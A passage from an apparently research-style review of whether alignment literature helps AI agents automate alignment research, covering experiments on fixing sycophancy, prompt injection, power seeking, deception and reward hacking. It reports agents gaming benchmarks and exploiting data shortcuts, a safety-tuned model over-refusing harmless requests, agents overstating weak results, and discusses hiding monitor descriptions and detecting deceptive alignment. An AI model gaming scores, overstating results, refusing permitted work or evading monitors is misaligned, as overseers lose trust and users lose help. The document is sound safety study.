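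These predictions are plausible, but the study didn't test them. The filtered model averaged 48% on the seven benchmarks and the ordinary one 49%, but none of them measures knowledge of alignment. Supplying the missing papers in the prompt might repair some of the damage, although a model with a poor general understanding of AI would probably benefit less from them.

Tice and colleagues leave room for filtering selected material, such as descriptions of monitoring methods, out of the training data. This would protect against a model that remembers how a monitor works while doing unrelated tasks. It would protect much less against an agent researching that monitor, because the agent would have the description in its prompt while the monitor was watching it.

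## Whether access to the literature makes AI systems better alignment researchers

An Anthropic experiment came close to testing whether the alignment literature helps AI agents do alignment research. Agents with a literature survey did better than agents without one, but there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even without the survey, the agents did fairly well because they could score every attempt on benchmarks and try again. On open-ended questions, which have no such score, agents with full access to the web wrote papers that experts rejected.

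### A survey for automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments. Each team of AARs had to fix one bad behaviour in a small open model. The ten behaviours were sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), complying with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

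Four agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first surveyed the literature. They divided the work into general safety training, methods for the particular behaviour, the causes of that behaviour and the pitfalls in measuring it, and recent related work. For each method they wrote an entry with the key idea, the training objective, when the method would help, and a step-by-step recipe. These entries look much more like the short how-to descriptions that helped reasoning models in Wu and colleagues' experiments than like ordinary papers.

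Five AARs based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the survey and a leaderboard, searched the web again, and wrote up its chosen method with at least five references. After a monitoring program approved the code, the AAR trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score to a forum that all five could read. Each round began in a fresh session so that old work didn't pile up in the prompt, and the AAR kept a memory file of what it had tried.

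The AARs could also add to the survey. One working on sycophancy found two papers from 2025 and 2026 on how to stop a model from losing old abilities while it learns new behaviour, and wrote a recipe for applying their methods to a model about the size of the one it was training. These papers may be too recent to be in the AAR's own training data, so finding them is the kind of help that access to the literature should provide.

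Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. For a benchmark *b* with a perfect score of 1, the share of the gap that a method closes is

closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b))

where baseline(b) is the model's score before the AAR trained it. The AAR's result is the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% give 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. The evaluator also rejects methods that clearly damage general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions.

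According to Anthropic, the AARs improved all ten behaviours, and the share of the gap they closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For each behaviour, the top methods also improved scores on a benchmark the AARs had never seen.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared these results with ideas from 28 people who had done technical safety research for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to search for papers. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the AARs, because the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the AARs' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. It is therefore better evidence that repeated attempts help than that reading does.

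### Runs with and without the survey

Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the sycophancy search with some parts of the setup removed to see which ones mattered. The table shows the best result among the first 150 scored methods.

| What the AARs could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Survey, web and forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and web | 17.1% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |
| Forum and a survey prepared in advance | 29.4% |

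Among AARs without web access, the survey seems to add 8.7 points. But AARs with both the survey and the web did 6.1 points worse than AARs with the survey alone. Web search is unlikely to do that much harm, so chance can probably produce differences of this size. AARs with neither did only 2.6 points worse than AARs with both. Chen, Wen and Kirchner call the results suggestive and report that repeated runs of the same condition varied by more than the gaps in the table.

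A larger experiment would be affordable. If results varied between runs with a standard deviation of nine points, about 17 runs with the survey and 17 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.7 points. Each run would use five AARs for 48 hours, which costs $960 at $4 per AAR per hour for model use. All 34 runs would therefore cost about $33,000 plus GPU time.

Sycophancy is also a poor choice of problem for measuring the value of the literature. Nearly all the AARs' methods built on a technique published in 2023, which Claude Opus 4.8 had almost certainly seen in pretraining, so AARs without the survey could still draw on it. An agent would know much less from pretraining about a problem whose main results are in a few forum posts. A survey might help more there, provided the agents writing it could find the posts.

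*PACE* (2026) offers another comparison, from mathematics. It tests an agent that tries to prove conjectures, keeping the models and tasks the same but varying access to the literature. The agent did better on all three measures with a fixed collection of earlier literature than with no web access. Mathematics is a favourable case for reading because an abstract may state a theorem that the agent can use directly in a proof. An alignment abstract more often reports that a method worked on certain models, and the agent still has to find out whether it works on its own models.

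*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, got strong results without a prepared survey. Nine AARs based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as a model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The AARs reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They all started with working code for the published methods, which is also a way of supplying literature. Since no AAR was tested without this code, its contribution is unknown.

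### Converging on familiar ideas

Reading could also make an agent less inventive. Of the methods that AARs proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, the technique from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute both patterns to the dominant literature.

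The survey may not be the cause, though, because AARs without assigned directions in the earlier study also settled quickly on a few approaches, such as self-training. The model could have learned this tendency from its training data, where the same literature dominates.

Convergence did little obvious harm to the scores. Across the ten behaviours, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no correlation between how widely the AARs explored and how well they did. They also ran two searches in which an AAR could test a method only if another model judged it surprising. The winning methods from these searches matched or beat those from ordinary searches on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the surprising method for sycophancy was worse.

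The AARs also got similar results whether they began with one researcher's proposal or chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each. Both sets of runs began with a survey full of human ideas, so the experiment can show only that one more idea adds little, not that AARs have no use for human ideas.

Vague directions did help in the earlier study. Wen and colleagues told one AAR to consider interpretability tools, another to reweight the training data, and so on. The team reached more than four times the human score with these hints and almost three times without them. In a similar test on jailbreaks, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave five AARs five different human ideas. The team explored more widely at first, but it lost that variety within about 20 methods and did no better than teams without human ideas. The two studies used different problems and models, so it is hard to say why their results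 differ.

The largest comparison of human and AI research ideas, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), covers 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science. For each paper, a language model picked out four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then each proposed an idea from the titles and abstracts of those works. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the human and AI ideas by motivation and method.

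Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas tried to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ones. People more often changed one specific thing. Replacing a component was the central move in 9% of human ideas, but only 1% of those from the two models that Chen, Zhao and Cohan examined more closely. If a monitor misses some kinds of sabotage, for instance, a person might replace the part that fails, while a model might propose combining the monitor with a probe from another paper.

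Reading the full text of earlier works didn't bring the models' ideas closer to human ones. For 1,000 of the papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the earlier works in full and replaced the abstracts with their own summaries. The share of a model's ideas that would need a different kind of motivation to match the human totals rose from 38% to 43% for Qwen3-8B and from 37% to 40% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Letting the models reason before answering also moved their ideas further from the human pattern.

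Nobody tested which of these ideas would work, so an unusual mix isn't necessarily a bad one. The study also compared the models' first attempts with human ideas that had survived months of work. The prompt asked for gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages a model to connect them, although Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that other wordings gave similar results. Neither of the models that read full papers is a frontier model. Still, the results are some evidence against expecting more complete papers in the prompt to give a model a researcher's range of ideas.

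### Open-ended questions with the whole web

Benchmarks make research easier to automate because they show whether an idea worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without that help. They gave the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model for tables of data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and access to the open web. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

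The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. But they tested their ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

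The agents also "engaged only shallowly with the literature", although they could read anything on the open web. Comparable papers would have shown them what kind of data and how many experiments reviewers expect. An agent that doesn't realise its experiment is too small has no reason to look for that information, and it may not change its plans even if it finds it.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

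### What papers leave out

Even an agent that reads carefully can't learn what a paper leaves out, most obviously failed attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated their sycophancy search under restrictions to find out why the winning method worked. AARs that could only train the model on example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap, even with full freedom in how they built the examples. When the AARs could also train the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%, and without restrictions it reached 26.4%. There was one run per restriction, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the difference of about 20 points between the most restricted searches and the unrestricted one is more than twice the 8.7 points that the survey seemed to add.

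An agent that had this information could avoid making 150 attempts to improve the example answers. A typical paper would describe only the method that worked and perhaps one comparison, so readers would repeat the failed attempts.

Wen and colleagues point out that AARs record their failures and dead ends by default, whereas human researchers seldom publish theirs. They suggest using these logs as training data for later AARs and as a searchable record. The seven-factor forecast recommends that human safety researchers release similar material.

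Some evidence suggests that such records help. The forum in the sycophancy experiment was a running log of what the other AARs had tried, and removing it lowered the result by 6.2 points, though this could again be chance. *YouRA* (2026) provides a better test. It reports that replacing a research agent's lasting record of hypotheses, evidence and failures with a short summary at each stage significantly lowered overall scores across 30 combinations of model and task. In tests of the agent's main components, the losses were larger for the soundness and significance of the research than for its novelty or clarity. However, the record came from the agent's own project, and another researcher's log may be harder to use.

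How an agent accesses the record also matters. Wen and colleagues tried storing findings in a database with keyword search, making them available through a remote search tool, and copying them all into each AAR's own files. Local copies worked best because an AAR could browse and come across findings it wouldn't have known to search for. With the remote tool, the AARs still wrote keyword-like queries. These are impressions from development runs rather than a controlled test, but they agree with Li, Zhang and colleagues' strong experimental results for plain file tools.

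Short records would fit easily in a prompt. The AARs wrote 1,601 method descriptions, or about 160 per behaviour. At roughly 2,000 tokens each, the descriptions for one behaviour would take up 320,000 tokens, a third of a one-million-token window, and cost $1.28 to read on Claude Opus 5.5. The scores would add few tokens. Full logs would be harder to fit. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked the AARs' work for cheating, each attempt's log was too long for a model to read at once, so they had it read in parts.

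A short record can mislead if it leaves out why an attempt failed. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method that scores badly because its training became unstable. A search program that uses only the score may drop the approach, while an agent that reads the training log can change a setting and run it again. If the record lists the method only as a failure, later agents may avoid a good idea because of one bad setting. A useful entry would include the error, the agent's explanation and how confident the agent was in that explanation.

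Human research is harder to record. Chen, Zhao and Cohan note that researchers also draw on tacit expertise, collaborations, reviewers' comments and long-term plans. Reviewers' comments already exist as text, but tacit expertise may not, because a researcher who distrusts a graph can't always explain why. One could record many such moments, including the graph, the doubt and what the researcher checked next, and hope that a model learns the pattern.

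These recordings of researchers at work may be more useful as training data than in a prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a model an invented mathematical operation, a few examples worked better in the prompt than in fine-tuning, but only fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew. Judgement probably takes many examples to learn, so if it behaves like that operation, fine-tuning will teach it better. This is a guess, since none of the experiments in this section gave an agent a human researcher's working notes.

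### Feedback as the rival bottleneck

Some researchers think automated alignment research lacks good feedback much more than it lacks text. Wen and colleagues write that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents may make up for poor research taste by running many cheap experiments, as long as someone can tell which results to trust.

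The results so far fit this view fairly well. AARs made progress on sycophancy with or without the survey, because they could see from benchmark scores which attempts had worked. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had access to the whole web but no such scores, and they failed. The comparison isn't clean, because the unpublished papers also required longer and more varied work than fixing one behaviour in a small model.

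Poor feedback can also mislead an agent. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a team of AARs only one benchmark for their work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on one the team hadn't seen and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). In another experiment, AARs spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of safety at once. The highest-scoring attempt got more than twice the score of the best acceptable one, but it also refused far more harmless requests, which the researchers detected with a check they had added in advance.

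The earlier study had similar trouble. On a mathematics task, an AAR noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the AARs' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the AARs' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, well below the best result of 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method too simply. They also warn that AARs tend to exploit features of the data and models they work on, which may be absent elsewhere.

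Much of alignment has no benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their ten behaviours partly because public tests already existed, and they say an AAR would have nothing to improve against when a failure is rare or newly discovered. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), in which Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors through. People could review more of the work, but they are slow and there aren't many of them. That shortage is one reason for automating alignment research, according to the talk *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*.

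Feedback doesn't always improve an agent's research. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received dozens of AI reviews that pointed out many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, but the agents only added caveats to their findings and continued with the same unpromising approach. Being told that an experiment is badly designed is of limited use to an agent that can't think of a better one. A survey of well-designed experiments on similar questions might help, as might worked cases like those suggested earlier for alignment concepts.

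The alignment literature can also improve the feedback itself. In both Anthropic studies, people decided what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark, partly to make sure the benchmark elicited the intended behaviour rather than confusion about the task. For a problem such as deceptive alignment, most of the difficulty is in choosing what to measure, because a deceptive model would pass the usual test. An agent would have to understand deceptive alignment before it could build a useful benchmark for it, and much of what people know about it is in alignment papers and forum posts.

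Researchers could test this directly by training models to have a hidden flaw, asking agents with and without the alignment literature to design an evaluation for that kind of flaw, and counting how many flawed models each evaluation catches and how many normal models it wrongly flags. This would give the researchers a clear score even though designing the evaluation is open-ended work. They would need to invent new flaws for each round, since an agent that had read about a particular flawed model could look up the answer.
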